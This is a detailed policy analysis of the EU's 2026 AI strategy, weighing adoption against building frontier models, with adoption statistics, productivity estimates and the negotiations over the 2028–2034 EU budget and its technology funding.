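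Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, and the wording does differ sharply. In that year's address, von der Leyen said "A European AI is crucial for our independence", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge*. But she had already argued for adoption in Paris in February 2025, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. She said then that bringing AI into particular industries "should be Europe's focus", while insisting that global leadership was "still up for grabs". She seems to have since given up the hope of leading at the frontier.

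She hasn't told Europeans to stop training models either, and she still promotes the gigafactories, which are partly meant for training. If Europe doesn't need frontier models, sites with hundreds of thousands of chips each are harder to justify, though companies also need a lot of computing power to run AI.

Mikkel Flyverbom, a professor at Copenhagen Business School who studies digital change, told the Danish news agency Ritzau it was a relief that she had turned away from the race. He said competing would be insanely expensive and Europe would lose anyway. Flyverbom accepts that dependence is a risk but thinks American companies have helped Europe by going first, because it is now cheaper and easier to adapt what they have made.

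The cost figures support his view. If the five big American companies are spending about $700 billion on AI this year, a European developer would need $35 billion a year to spend a twentieth as much. All private AI investment in the EU in 2025 came to less than half of that $35 billion.

The claim about data is weaker. Europe probably does have better factory data than the United States, because manufacturing matters more to its economy. But the International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and 85,000 in all of Europe, so Chinese factories are probably producing more of the data that robot developers want. A German machine builder can also share its data with Google if Google has the better model, and much of the profit would then go to an American company.

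In the same speech, von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and said she would bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss it. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) describes the aim as supporting efforts the industry is already making. Slower progress would suit her strategy, because it would shrink the gap in ability even if Europe stayed the same number of months behind. But Europe has no frontier laboratory to slow down, so it can offer the Americans little apart from access to its market.

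### What leaders discussed in Dublin

Von der Leyen hoped national leaders would back this strategy when they met in Dublin. The European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) dates the meeting to 13 November and lists AI and support for Ukraine as its subjects. António Costa, who called the meeting, wanted leaders to discuss Europe's competitiveness, its "AI sovereignty" and its part in international rules for AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026).

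Two outsiders were due to brief EU leaders, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*. They were Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who has an obvious interest in a European frontier developer, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns that AI could escape human control. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reported that a paper prepared for the meeting listed advanced models among the things Europe buys from abroad, along with computing, cloud services, chips and software.

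The leaders did not choose between the two strategies. Nobody had expected formal decisions from an informal meeting, and Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026) concluded in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* that questions about AI investment remained unresolved. In his closing remarks, Costa called for both faster adoption, in line with von der Leyen's speech, and fewer critical dependencies, in line with the letter. He said the leaders would return to AI in February 2027.

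The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was closer to the signatories' position. He wanted more investment and quicker decisions, and said European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers within Europe, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December. France has Mistral and the Netherlands has ASML, so they have more to gain from building frontier models than most member states.

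### The industrial AI blueprint

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe gave von der Leyen a plan for carrying out her strategy, *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity – A Human-Centric Blueprint*. Snabe is a Danish executive who once co-led the software company SAP. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens (观察者网, *追赶中美只剩12至18个月？*, 2026). He advises the Commission without pay until 31 March 2027.

The European Commission says in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that it checked for conflicts of interest before appointing him, and that he would suspend his seats on Google Cloud's advisory board and the board of the AI company C3.ai. Siemens sells factory equipment and software, so it stands to gain from a plan to put AI into factories. His choice of sectors therefore deserves close scrutiny, though an envoy for industrial AI does need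 to know something about industry.

Snabe was originally going to deliver a conventional report in March 2027. He said at the press conference that AI was developing too fast to wait, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). The Commission had promised in September to present "game changing initiatives" in November, so the plan had changed at least ten weeks before the press conference. The blueprint therefore wasn't an answer to The54's letter, although it came out only 12 days after the press reported the letter.

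EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) gives the fullest account of its contents.

| Part of the blueprint | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Six priority sectors | Health; transport; farming and food; defence and space; advanced manufacturing; robotics |
| Four technology layers | AI models; governance; energy and compute; semiconductors |
| Four conditions for faster progress | Simpler rules; more data sharing; certification of AI models; targeted financing |

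Robotics is an addition to the Commission's September list, which had five sectors. The blueprint also proposes ten initiatives for the Commission and industry to pursue, each with a goal for 2030 and steps to complete within 12 months. They include AI for preventive healthcare and precision farming, responsible defence systems, a stronger European role in advanced chips, and the target of 15% of the world's computing capacity. B.T. reports that Snabe also wants a European company or centre to design chips.

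The goals seem to vary a lot in difficulty. A hospital could plausibly start a pilot project in preventive care within a year. Tripling Europe's share of the world's computing power depends on chips, electricity and hundreds of billions of euros that Snabe doesn't control.

### What the blueprint says about European models

Snabe accepts that Europe is "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI but thinks Europe can still gain a large advantage in using it. But he also recommends that Europe develop its own language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity.

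Industrial models are easier to build than frontier models. A model that predicts when a turbine will fail needs good data about turbines and fairly little compute, and it doesn't have to write essays or prove theorems. Siemens or a university could train one without being able to build a frontier model.

Cybersecurity is different because defenders who use a weaker model than the attackers may miss flaws that the attackers find. That is why European authorities waited about five months for Anthropic's Mythos. Open-weight models did much worse than the leading American ones in government tests, and a European cybersecurity model that was a year behind would be a poor substitute, even if it worked well in an emergency. The blueprint's recommendation therefore seems to need something close to a frontier model, but von der Leyen says Europe needn't lead in developing those. The two positions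 are compatible only if Europe builds one very strong model specialised in cybersecurity, and nobody has yet shown that such a model can keep up with the best general ones.

### The window of 12 to 18 months

Euronews and other outlets reported that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China. In the sentence B.T. quotes from the blueprint, however, Snabe estimates that Europe has about that long to create momentum and direction, so that it can compete for leadership in the responsible use of industrial AI. A region can set a direction in a year, but building a competitor to Anthropic would take longer and isn't one of the blueprint's goals.

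Counting from the end of November 2026, the window closes between November 2027 and May 2028. Most of the gigafactories will probably open after that, and the EU's next long-term budget does not start until January 2028. The EU can mainly finish rules, certification and data-sharing agreements in time.

The deadline is also hard to reconcile with the argument for using AI instead of building it. If followers can adopt AI cheaply after others have paid to develop it, Europe would lose little more than a year or two of gains by waiting that long. If the delay would make Europe lose the race, following isn't as cheap as Flyverbom suggests. Snabe could reply that customers get locked in. Once a hospital chain has rebuilt its routines around one foreign supplier's system, a European competitor arriving in 2029 will struggle to win its business. That seems right for complete systems that include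 equipment, training and certification, but less so for the models inside them, which are fairly easy to replace.

The blueprint isn't binding, and the Commission has promised only to review its recommendations, on which the public can comment until 22 January 2027.

Beyond industry, the plan also includes proposals to reform taxation and the welfare state, according to HuffPost Greece's *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (2026). European governments raise much of their money from taxes on wages, so they would lose revenue if companies replaced staff with AI. If the companies bought that AI from America, much of the profit would also go untaxed in Europe. People who argue for adoption seldom mention this cost of relying on foreign models.

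According to 观察者网's headline, people widely mocked the blueprint. The outlet is Chinese and critical of the EU, so its headline is weak evidence of how Europeans received the blueprint.

### How many companies use AI

Von der Leyen said in August 2026 that European businesses were already adopting AI about as fast as American ones. The surveys mostly support this if "adopting" means using AI at all.

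Surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 8% of companies with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2023. The share rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), its main plan for encouraging adoption, cited the 2024 figure and called adoption limited.

| Companies with ten or more employees, 2025 | Share using AI |
|---|---|
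| Denmark | 42% |
| Finland | 38% |
| Sweden | 35% |
| EU average | 20% |
| Bulgaria | 8.5% |
| Poland | 8.4% |
| Romania | 5% |
| Small companies (10 to 49 employees), EU | 17% |
| Medium-sized companies (50 to 249), EU | 30% |
| Large companies (250 or more), EU | 55% |

AI use probably varies far more within Europe than between Europe and America. A Danish company is about eight times as likely to use AI as a Romanian one. Differences in industry mix, digital skills and firm size probably explain this gap. A shortage of frontier models or EU regulation can't explain it, because companies in both countries can buy the same models and are subject to the same AI Act. Poland, where the letter began and where Donald Tusk plans to host an AI summit, ranks near the bottom in companies' use of AI.

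These figures differ greatly from the 91% that McKinsey found for European organisations because the two surveys cover different respondents. McKinsey surveys managers who choose to answer, many of them at large companies, and counts an organisation as using AI if any part of it does. Eurostat's sample also includes small businesses, such as a bakery chain with 15 employees.

The closest American equivalent comes from the Census Bureau, which found that about 18% of companies were using AI at the end of 2025. Its survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less, and asks only about the previous two weeks. Both differences lower the American figure, so American companies are probably somewhat ahead when measured the same way. The European Investment Bank asked firms in both places the same questions in 2025 and found that 37% of EU firms and 36% of American firms used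 generative AI, though American firms tended to use it in more parts of the business.

No survey of Chinese companies matches Eurostat's. In August 2025, the Chinese government set an adoption target for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it didn't define penetration in a way that allows a comparison with Europe.

In all the surveys, a firm whose receptionist drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its factory around AI. This is a serious weakness, because the figures give almost no information about the second kind of use, which is the kind von der Leyen wants.

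### What the use of AI is worth

Estimates of the economic gain from AI differ by a factor of about ten. The economist Daron Acemoglu published one of the lowest in 2024, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The calculation has three steps:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, weighted by their value.
2. For about 23% of those tasks, companies would find it profitable to use AI within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks.
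3. AI would lower the cost of those tasks by about 14%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. In the same year, Philippe Aghion, who later signed The54's letter, and Simon Bunel put larger estimates from other research into the same formula. Their middle result was about 0.68 percentage points *a year*, or around 7% over ten years.

AI can do far more now than it could in 2024, so Acemoglu's first two inputs look much too low. Aghion's figure could still be too high, since companies may take years to reorganise around tools they already have.

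Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that AI would raise Europe's productivity by about 1% in total over five years. For the EU, that would be worth roughly $200 billion a year by the end of the period. OpenAI, by comparison, earns $25 billion a year worldwide. On these figures, the users of AI gain several times as much as the developers, which supports von der Leyen's argument.

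The result depends on competition among developers. As long as several sell similar models, none can charge a European bank anything near what the model is worth to the bank. If one developer pulled far ahead, it could raise its price and keep much of the $200 billion. Open-weight models help even companies that never use them, because they limit what any developer can charge for ordinary work.

Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues studied about 12,000 European firms for the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank. They found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average without reducing employment in the short run. The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms, and firms that spent more on training gained more.

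If the whole EU reached Denmark's rate of adoption, another 22% of companies would use AI. If each became 4% more productive, output would rise by about 0.9%, or $180 billion a year. That is about 12 times what private investors put into EU AI companies in 2025. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the companies that haven't adopted AI are mostly small, and small firms gained the least in the study. Even a third of that gain would be about $60 billion a year, and it wouldn't require building a frontier model.

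Supporters of industrial AI sometimes use much bigger numbers. The World Economic Forum's *Why targeting specific industry needs can make Europe an AI powerhouse* says AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. That figure comes from a 2017 forecast by PwC, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. The forecast predates every large language model in use today.

According to the same article, manufacturing makes up nearly 15% of the EU's GDP. If every European manufacturer became 4% more productive, the whole economy would grow by only 0.6%. Banks, shops, law firms and government offices make up a much larger share of the economy, and existing models can already do much of the kind of work they do. Most of these aren't among Snabe's six sectors. The blueprint may therefore focus on the industries Europe is proudest of instead of those where it would gain the most.

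### Whether late adopters catch up cheaply

Europe has followed the United States in adopting a major technology before, with mixed results. Between about 1995 and 2005, companies in both places bought computers, many of them with the same American chips and software, but productivity growth sped up only in the United States.

*Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, compared British workplaces owned by American multinationals with those owned by other foreign companies. Both groups operated under British law and had access to the same machines, but the American-owned workplaces got more out of their computers, mainly because of how they managed people.

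This helps von der Leyen's case because the gain didn't depend on who made the technology, but it also damages her case by showing that Europe can buy a technology and still miss most of the benefit. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found a similar pattern in the spread of 25 technologies over two centuries. Poorer countries came to adopt new technologies sooner, but the gap in how intensively countries used them grew. An adoption strategy should therefore spend at least as much on training and management as on software. The blueprint's four conditions include neither training nor management.

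Catching up on access to models has been cheap so far. The best open-weight models seemed to trail the leading models by only about three months before the latest index lowered open-weight models' scores. A company that first adopted AI in 2026 could also avoid paying for the poor models its competitors bought in 2023. Being three months behind hardly matters for summarising notes or answering customers.

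A delay in getting the best model matters much more where only the first to finish wins. Suppose a developer kept its best model in-house for a year and used it to look for new drugs. A Belgian drug company using the public version might find the same molecule six months later, when the developer already held the patent. The Belgian company would lose even though its model was excellent by any earlier standard. The same applies to developing new materials, designing chips and finding software flaws, and above all to research on AI itself, where a private lead could help a developer widen that lead.

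American developers have already withheld models for safety reasons. Anthropic limits Mythos to approved organisations, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. They still have a strong incentive to sell most of what they make, since they need revenue to pay for their data centres. That incentive would weaken if one of them earned more from using its best model than from renting it out. Von der Leyen's strategy wouldn't work well in that case, because adopting AI faster wouldn't help. Europe would need a frontier developer of its own, an agreement on access that Washington would honour, or rules that stop a dominant developer from keeping such advantages to itself.

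### The 2025 objection from 73 scientists

How far Europe can safely trail depends on how quickly AI improves, and von der Leyen has been criticized before for predicting its pace. In a speech on the EU budget in May 2025, she said experts had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added.

That November, 73 scientists asked the European Commission's president in an open letter to withdraw the statement. When asked for its evidence, the Commission had cited remarks by the heads of AI companies. The scientists called those remarks marketing, shaped by profit and ideology rather than evidence, and said she shouldn't repeat them as fact.

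Her statement has held up better as a forecast than the scientists probably expected. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the result. After that, it would be hard to argue that AI hasn't approached human reasoning in mathematics.

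If she meant that AI would match people at every kind of task, that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 did 41% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index at least as well as a human professional, up from 2.5% for the best system a year earlier. In the same month, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of questions that people find easy. The five best models averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently, and their mistakes were mostly in interpreting pictures.

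The scientists' complaint about method still holds. A company head who predicts rapid progress while raising money may be right, but the prediction is weak evidence when it is made. By 2026, politicians who wanted to say how fast AI was improving could use independent tests and checked proofs instead.

Von der Leyen still sometimes repeats what AI executives say. In September she told the Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on AI that improves itself. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, complained to Soares and Jahangir that she had copied the rhetoric of Anthropic's Dario Amodei almost wholesale. Executives gain less from announcing dangers than from announcing breakthroughs, so this claim deserves somewhat more trust, but a slowdown could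 also protect the companies that are already ahead.

Faster progress strengthens the case for both building frontier models and spreading the use of AI, so it does not settle the choice between them. Better models make AI more valuable to the people who use it, but also make it a greater disadvantage to depend on whoever controls those models.

### Yearly targets and an AI index

The letter's fifth demand is for published targets that national leaders review every year, which would at least produce evidence on which strategy is working. Targets for investment and compute mostly measure the building of models, and a target for adoption measures the use of AI, so leaders could adopt the whole list without choosing between the strategies. Snabe's ten initiatives have goals for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months, but they don't require national leaders to check whether anyone has taken them.

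The EU's record with published targets is mostly discouraging. In 2002 its leaders agreed to raise spending on research and development to 3% of GDP by 2010, but spending is still only a little over 2%. The later Digital Decade programme set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but EU auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's own forecast was under 12%. The programme also aims for three-quarters of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, and the Commission already publishes a progress report every year.

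The signatories would add the attention of presidents and prime ministers, who find it harder than officials do to ignore a bad result for their own country. This seems most likely to work for the adoption target. Eurostat already collects the figures by country, and Denmark shows that high adoption is possible. The Polish or Romanian government could also act to improve its own result without waiting for the other 26 member states. National governments have much less control over compute, because Europe's share depends heavily on what American companies decide to build.

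The signatories also plan an AI index, which would be most useful if it measured ability, ownership and use separately. A single score could rise because Romanian companies had bought more American software, and readers would take the rise as a sign that Europe was catching up at the frontier. The method should also stay fixed for several years. Mistral Large 4 lost 13 points in October because a testing firm changed its exam, and a government that had promised to raise its score would have struggled to explain such a drop to voters. Someone other than the signatories should probably calculate the index, since many of them run companies that would benefit from a low score.

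## Whether the 2028–2034 budget is the last chance

Yearly reviews of targets would cost very little, but most of what the signatories want needs public money. They claim that whatever the EU doesn't secure in its next long-term budget "will not exist before 2035". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the EU launched the gigafactory programme in the fifth year of its current seven-year budget. A weaker version is probably right, because once a budget is running, the EU can usually find only a few billion euros for technology. It has found much larger sums only for emergencies such as war.

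### How the EU makes its long-term budget

The long-term budget sets the most the EU may spend over seven years, in total and in each broad area. It takes several steps:

1. The European Commission proposes the figures. It did so for 2028–2034 in July 2025.
2. Governments negotiate over a "negotiating box", a draft of the disputed rules and sums. The country that chairs the Council's meetings writes it, and the chair changes every six months. Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland have each produced one.
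3. The 27 national leaders agree on the total and how to divide it. Any one of them can block a deal, because the Council has to adopt the budget unanimously.
4. The European Parliament approves or rejects the result by a majority of its members. It can't amend the budget at this stage, but governments have to take its likely vote into account.
5. The Parliament and the Council negotiate a separate law for each spending programme, such as the European Competitiveness Fund. The Parliament can amend these laws, and most need only a qualified majority of governments.
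6. Every year, the Parliament and the Council agree on an annual budget within the seven-year limits.

Governments also have to agree unanimously on where the money comes from, and each country then has to approve that decision under its own constitution.

The leaders could reserve money for AI in their deal, as the signatories want, or the Parliament and the Council could do so later in the programme laws, which they will probably still be negotiating in 2027. The leaders' deal matters more for the size of the funds, but legislators could reserve part of a fund for AI even if the deal doesn't mention it.

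### Where the talks stood in early December 2026

The special summit in late November ended without a deal, and leaders planned to resume negotiations on 17 and 18 December, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026). Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported serious doubt that they would agree by the end of the year.

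The proposed total has shrunk with every draft. The Commission asked for €1.98 trillion, Cyprus suggested €1.95 trillion in June, and Ireland suggested €1.83 trillion in October. On 21 November, five days before the summit, António Costa proposed €1.78 trillion. Germany, the Netherlands and other countries that pay in more than they receive had resisted the Commission's total, according to The Brussels Times' *EUCO President Costa wants to cut EU budget by over €200 billion* (2026).

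The Parliament opposes the cuts in Ireland's draft. Its lead negotiators said in October that the draft "cannot be the starting point for an agreement", as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU budget battle intensifies as Parliament rejects Irish Presidency draft* (2026). One of them, Carla Tavares, objected to a 12.8% cut to competitiveness funding, compared with 8% for the budget as a whole. The negotiators also complained that Ireland had not dealt with new sources of revenue.

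Costa proposed new revenue, including a levy on large companies' digital services. The American companies that supply Europe's AI would presumably pay much of this levy, so it could cause another dispute with Washington. Without new revenue, governments would have to pay more or cut spending further. The EU also has to set aside €168 billion over the seven years to repay its pandemic borrowing, about three times what the Commission proposed for digital technology.

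The Council of the EU (2026) said in a July note that leaders wanted a deal in 2026 so that legislators would have 2027 to pass the programme laws. They need that time if money is to reach recipients without interruption in January 2028. EBD (2025), the German branch of the European Movement, said a decision was needed by summer 2027 at the latest. France's presidential election in April 2027 could make a deal harder in the first half of that year.

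Missing the deadline would mainly delay the new money, not eliminate it. If there is no new budget by January 2028, the EU treaty extends the 2027 spending limits. Leaders agreed on the current budget only in July 2020, less than six months before it began. A long delay would still hurt AI projects, because the Competitiveness Fund doesn't exist yet and can't start without its own law.

### The sums for technology

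The figures below are in current prices, which allow for expected inflation. They come from the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), the draft that Cyprus presented in June, and from the November votes of the Parliament's industry committee.

| | 2021–2027 | Commission's proposal | Council draft, June 2026 | Parliament's committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Competitiveness Fund | €47bn (earlier programmes) | €234bn | €225bn | €264bn |
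| Digital part of the fund | €11bn | €55bn | €53bn | – |
| Horizon Europe, the research programme | €88bn | €175bn | €168bn | €200bn |
| Reserved for AI in the budget | – | No sum | No sum | – |

The committee's figures come from two 2026 Brussels Times articles, *MEPs back €30b budget increase to tackle EU’s critical energy and defence* and *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*. The committee also wants a reserve of about €10 billion in the Competitiveness Fund for unforeseen challenges, but governments haven't accepted any of the committee's proposals.

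Some reports may give lower figures for the June draft because it also states its sums in 2025 prices. In those prices, the digital part is €46.5 billion, or €43.6 billion without its contribution to a scheme that guarantees investments.

Costa's November proposal would raise competitiveness spending by 120% and Horizon Europe by 57% compared with 2021–2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). Horizon Europe would rise from the €88 billion in the table to about €138 billion. If "competitiveness" means the budget's whole competitiveness heading, that heading would get about €485 billion, 18% less than the Commission wanted. If the digital part were also cut by 18%, it would get about €45 billion.

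Even €45 billion would be about four times what the EU's digital programmes get now, so the signatories are asking for a guaranteed share of funds that are likely to grow a lot anyway. But much of the Competitiveness Fund has little to do with AI companies. In the June draft, more than half goes to defence, security and space.

The June draft mentions AI only once, as a technology that should help the EU save money on its own administration. It reserves no money for AI research, models or computing.

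The draft does partly meet another of the signatories' requests. It would let the Competitiveness Fund favour European organisations when awarding money, "where necessary and appropriate". This could help a company like Mistral win EU funding ahead of an American rival, but it isn't a general rule for public purchasing.

### What reserving money for AI would change

The EU already reserves money for many other purposes. In the June draft, farmers get at least €294 billion in income support and fisheries at least €4 billion. Projects that help armies move across borders get €17 billion of the transport budget.

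Without a reserved sum, an AI institute would compete for funding with chip factories, cloud services and other digital projects. It might do well in 2028 and get little in 2030, which would make it hard to offer scientists the long contracts it has to offer and to replace its chips every few years. If €2 billion were reserved for AI, the institute would still compete with other AI projects, but officials couldn't give the money to a chip factory.

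The drawback is that the EU would have to spend the money on AI even if the proposals were poor. Officials could also meet the target without funding anything the signatories had in mind, by relabelling other projects. They might count a hospital's new booking system as an AI project because it includes a chatbot. Defining AI spending narrowly, for example as computing time for researchers, would make this harder.

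Reserving money for AI would also favour spending on what Europe seems to lack today. Someone drawing up a seven-year AI budget in 2020 would be unlikely to have planned for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The EU would probably do better to reserve a total for AI and decide every two years or so how to divide it between compute, institutes and adoption.

### An example of scale

If the EU reserved €20 billion for AI, well over a third of the digital part of the June draft, it would spend about €2.9 billion a year over seven years. Officials expect each public euro in the gigafactories to attract two private ones. At that ratio, public and private spending together would be about €8.6 billion a year.

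If the five big American companies are spending about $700 billion on AI this year, they average $140 billion each, or roughly €122 billion at $1.15 to the euro. Europe's €8.6 billion would equal less than four weeks of one company's average spending.

| Assumed EU money for AI, 2028–2034 | Per year | Per year with private money | Share of one American company's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
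| €20bn | €2.9bn | €8.6bn | 7% |
| €53bn (the whole digital part) | €7.5bn | €22.5bn | 18% |
| €284bn | €41bn | €122bn | 100% |

The EU would have to reserve €284 billion to match the spending of a single American company, which is more than the whole Competitiveness Fund and nearly as much as farmers' guaranteed income support. Even this comparison favours Europe, because it assumes that American spending stops growing and that none of the private money would have been invested without EU funding.

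So the budget can't finance a European rival to Google, whatever leaders decide in December. But €20 billion would pay for a lot of cheaper projects. Even ten flagship institutes with 4,000 chips each would probably cost no more than half of that, including staff, electricity and replacement chips.

### Who would lose from a larger share for AI

If legislators reserved the money inside the Competitiveness Fund or Horizon Europe, other researchers and technology companies would get less. University associations are already asking for at least €200 billion for Horizon Europe and for a balance between fields, including the humanities, according to EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026). An AI institute would compete with some of their members for funding.

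If leaders enlarged those funds without raising the total budget, farmers and poorer regions would be the most likely to lose money. National and regional plans, which include farm support, make up about 44% of the budget in the June draft. Moving 1% of the money for these plans to AI would provide €8.6 billion.

Before their June summit, 16 southern and eastern countries formed a coalition to protect regional and farm funds, according to ACA, an association for international cooperation in higher education. The Brussels Times' *Ireland proposes €140 billion EU budget cut* (2026) reported that Ireland's October draft budget spared both.

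Cyprus's June draft cut the Commission's proposed total by €37 billion, with €23 billion of that coming from the competitiveness heading. National and regional plans lost only about €1 billion. This also suggests that technology loses more than farming when governments cut the budget, which is a fair argument for reserving money for AI early.

Costa's proposal cuts foreign aid and other external spending more, by 21% from the Commission's plan, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). People outside the EU don't have a vote in the negotiations, so this is probably the easiest area to cut.

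A government can want a smaller budget and still support AI. Germany wants a smaller total but has made modernising the budget a condition of any deal, according to the French think tank IDDRI. It might accept a larger share for technology if farm or regional spending fell. Poland's Donald Tusk backed the signatories, but his country has been the largest recipient of EU regional money, so cutting regional spending to fund their requests would be awkward for him.

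### Where money could come from after 2028

The EU has several ways to find money for AI after the budget begins. The limits below come from the June draft, and governments can still change them.

The Flexibility Instrument, a fund for unforeseen needs, would have a little over €2 billion a year for the whole EU. AI would struggle to qualify because 59 people wrote to leaders about the need in 2026, making it hard to call unforeseen. The competitiveness heading also has an unallocated margin of €8 billion over the seven years.

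The EU could redeploy money by spending up to 20% more or less on a programme than it first planned. For the Competitiveness Fund, 20% is about €45 billion. The overall limits still apply, so most of any increase would have to come from other programmes. Officials could also take money from a fund that the signatories thought was secure.

National governments would hold back 15% of much of their regional money until a mid-term review of the budget. Leaving out farmers' guaranteed support, this comes to roughly €85 billion, more than the whole digital part of the Competitiveness Fund. Governments could spend up to two-thirds of it on farming and rural areas, which would leave at least €28 billion for other needs. A region could use some of that to help local companies adopt AI, but combining money from many regions to build one large institute would be much harder.

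If another country joined the EU before 2035, governments would have to revise the budget. This would reopen negotiations, although much of any extra money would go to the new member.

The European Investment Bank, the EU's public bank, mostly makes loans. Under the draft budget, the EU would guarantee up to €70 billion of investments by the bank and other public lenders, and set aside at least €17 billion towards possible losses. The bank can also start programmes at any time. In 2025 it launched TechEU, which was meant to provide €70 billion for technology by the end of 2027. Loans and guarantees suit a data centre with paying customers, but not a research institute that gives its results away and so has no revenue to repay a loan.

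National spending is the clearest objection to the claim that the 2028–2034 budget is Europe's last chance. Governments in the EU together spend more than 40 times as much each year as the EU itself does. Germany created a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, and the EU's budget timetable doesn't prevent Germany or France from paying for AI in 2030. But Bulgaria can't spend as much as Germany, and 27 separate programmes could duplicate each other's work.

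The EU can also borrow money and lend it to governments. It agreed on €150 billion of loans for defence in May 2025, less than three months after the Commission announced the plan. The June draft would allow up to €395 billion of further loans in a severe crisis. A long ban on American AI might conceivably count as one, but a steadily growing gap probably wouldn't. Germany and the Netherlands usually oppose common debt for ordinary spending.

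### What the EU has found in the current budget

The record since 2021 is a better test of the signatories' claim than the rules are. The table lists some of the larger additions and changes the EU made after the current budget began.

| Agreed | Purpose | EU money | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chips Act | €3.3bn | Mostly existing programmes |
| 2024 | Strategic technologies | €1.5bn | New money, for defence only |
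| 2024 | Ukraine | €50bn | €17bn from the budget, €33bn in loans |
| 2025 | Defence | €150bn | Borrowing, for loans to governments |
| 2026 | AI gigafactories | Up to €5bn | Mainly existing programmes |

The strategic technologies case best supports the signatories' argument. In June 2023 the Commission asked for €10 billion of new money for digital, clean and biological technologies. Eight months later, leaders agreed to €1.5 billion and gave all of it to defence research. In the same deal they agreed to €50 billion for Ukraine. They could raise large sums halfway through a budget, but they didn't think technology was urgent enough to do so.

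Smaller additions are easier to make. In September 2026 the Commission added €500 million to Horizon Europe for 2026 and 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Horizon Europe gains €500m boost as EU expands research agenda to SMEs* (2026). That raised the programme's budget for the two years by about 3.5%. Nearly half of the money in the two new calls for proposals is for nature and biodiversity.

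The gigafactories are the best counterexample to the signatories' claim that unsecured money "will not exist". They were not part of the plan when the current 2021–2027 budget began, so the same claim about that budget would have been wrong.

The gigafactories do limited damage to the argument because the EU mostly funded them by moving money that it had already promised to technology and research, which is weak evidence that it can increase the total. The Commission said in 2025 that the first EU funding would come from existing programmes with a digital side, including Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU, and that governments could add regional funds. Governments have to provide up to €5 billion more from their own budgets.

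The same example suggests that money reserved for AI could still be moved elsewhere. Digital Europe had a seven-year budget too, and the EU took money from it for chips and then for gigafactories. If leaders reserve €20 billion for AI in 2027, a later Commission could ask to spend some of it on whatever seems more urgent in 2031. A minimum sum written into the programme laws would protect the money better, because the Commission would need the Parliament and the Council to agree before spending less.
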